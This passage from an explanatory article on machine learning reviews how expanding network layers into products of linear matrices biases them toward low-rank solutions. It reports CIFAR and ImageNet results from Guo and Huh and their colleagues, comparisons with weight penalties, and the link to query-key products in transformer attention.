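They found the same trend with several optimisers, including Adam and an evolutionary search that uses no gradients. They also found it when they kept the best of 100,000 random draws, although those draws did not fit the data exactly. They conclude that much of the bias comes from the parametrisation, and conjecture that low-rank functions occupy a larger share of weight space in deeper networks.

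They then expanded an image network with four convolutional and two dense layers. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 57.0 per cent to 61.2 with an expansion factor of 2 and 63.5 with a factor of 4, then fell to 61.5 with a factor of 8. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 86.9 per cent to 89.1 with a factor of 2 and was 88.0 with a factor of 8. Most of the gain came from expanding the convolutions, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Expanding only the dense layers by a factor of 8 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by a percentage point. These figures are the best test accuracies at any time during training, so they are somewhat optimistic for every network.

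Huh and colleagues also compared the expansion with explicit penalties on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network | 57.0% |
| Original, squared-weight penalty | 57.0% |
| Original, nuclear-norm penalty | 58.1% |
| Original, ℓ₁ penalty | 60.0% |
| Expanded by 2 | 61.2% |
| Expanded by 2, squared-weight penalty | 61.1% |
| Expanded by 2, ℓ₁ penalty | 63.3% |

For a matrix split into two factors, penalising the squared weights of the factors has the same best solution as penalising the nuclear norm of the product. Yet in this table, the expanded network with the squared-weight penalty was three points more accurate than the original network with a nuclear-norm penalty, and no more accurate than the expanded network without any penalty. This suggests that most of the gain came from the starting weights and the path of gradient descent. The conclusion is tentative because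 the penalties may have differed in strength, and because the equivalence for convolutions depends on how the filters are arranged into a matrix.

### Where the gains shrink

Both groups also tested larger networks on ImageNet, a dataset of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Guo and colleagues used a modified AlexNet and changed only the number of channels in its last convolutional layer.

| Source | Network | Original accuracy | Gain from expansion, in points |
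|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | MobileNet | 66.5% | 2.9 |
| Guo and colleagues | MobileNetV2 | 63.8% | 1.9 |
| Guo and colleagues | ShuffleNetV2 0.5× | 56.9% | 0.5 |
| Guo and colleagues | AlexNet, 128 channels | 46.7% | 2.9 |
| Guo and colleagues | AlexNet, 256 channels | 54.1% | 1.4 |
| Guo and colleagues | AlexNet, 512 channels | 58.4% | 0.4 |
| Huh and colleagues | AlexNet | 57.3% | 1.8 |
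| Huh and colleagues | ResNet-10 | 62.8% | 0.9 |
| Huh and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 67.3% | 0.4 |

Huh and colleagues found that expansion made ResNet-34 and deeper ResNets worse. They think the extra layers push these networks too far towards low rank. That fits the decline with depth in their results, but it does not directly explain why the gain in Guo and colleagues' AlexNet experiments shrank as the network became wider at a fixed depth. Extra linear layers may help less when the original network is already large enough to train well.

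Later work used the same idea for narrower purposes. *DO-Conv* (2020) expands the filters of convolutional layers during training, then merges the extra weights into them afterwards. It also notes that an expanded compact network still cannot match the performance of mainstream ones. *Boosting Pruned Networks with Linear Over-parameterization* (2022) expands a pruned network, fine-tunes it and then contracts it again.

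Low rank can only help if a low-rank solution suits the task. Ledent and colleagues proved that the number of examples a linear network needs grows roughly as its rank times the sum of its input and output dimensions. For a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5, which has 10,000 entries, that is 1,000 examples before constants and logarithms. The bound is lower for a low-rank solution that fits the data, but it does not guarantee that training finds one. Huh and colleagues found that deep ReLU networks struggled to fit even the training data when the target was a linear function of high rank.

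Transformers, the networks behind large language models, contain a product of this kind. An attention head scores two tokens, represented by vectors x and y, as xᵀW_QᵀW_K y, with no nonlinearity between the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K. Weight decay on the two matrices therefore acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. The factorisation also restricts the function class when the head is narrower than the token vectors, as it usually is by a wide margin. For example, with vectors of length 4,096 and a head of width 128, the product has rank at most 128.

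Ledent and colleagues note that other researchers have observed low-rank structure in large language models. That alone doesn't show that factorising the weights improves the models' predictions. A clean test would compare a product of matrices with a single matrix limited to the same rank, using the same data and the same starting function. The largest models in the image experiments above were residual networks of moderate size, and the gains had already disappeared in those.
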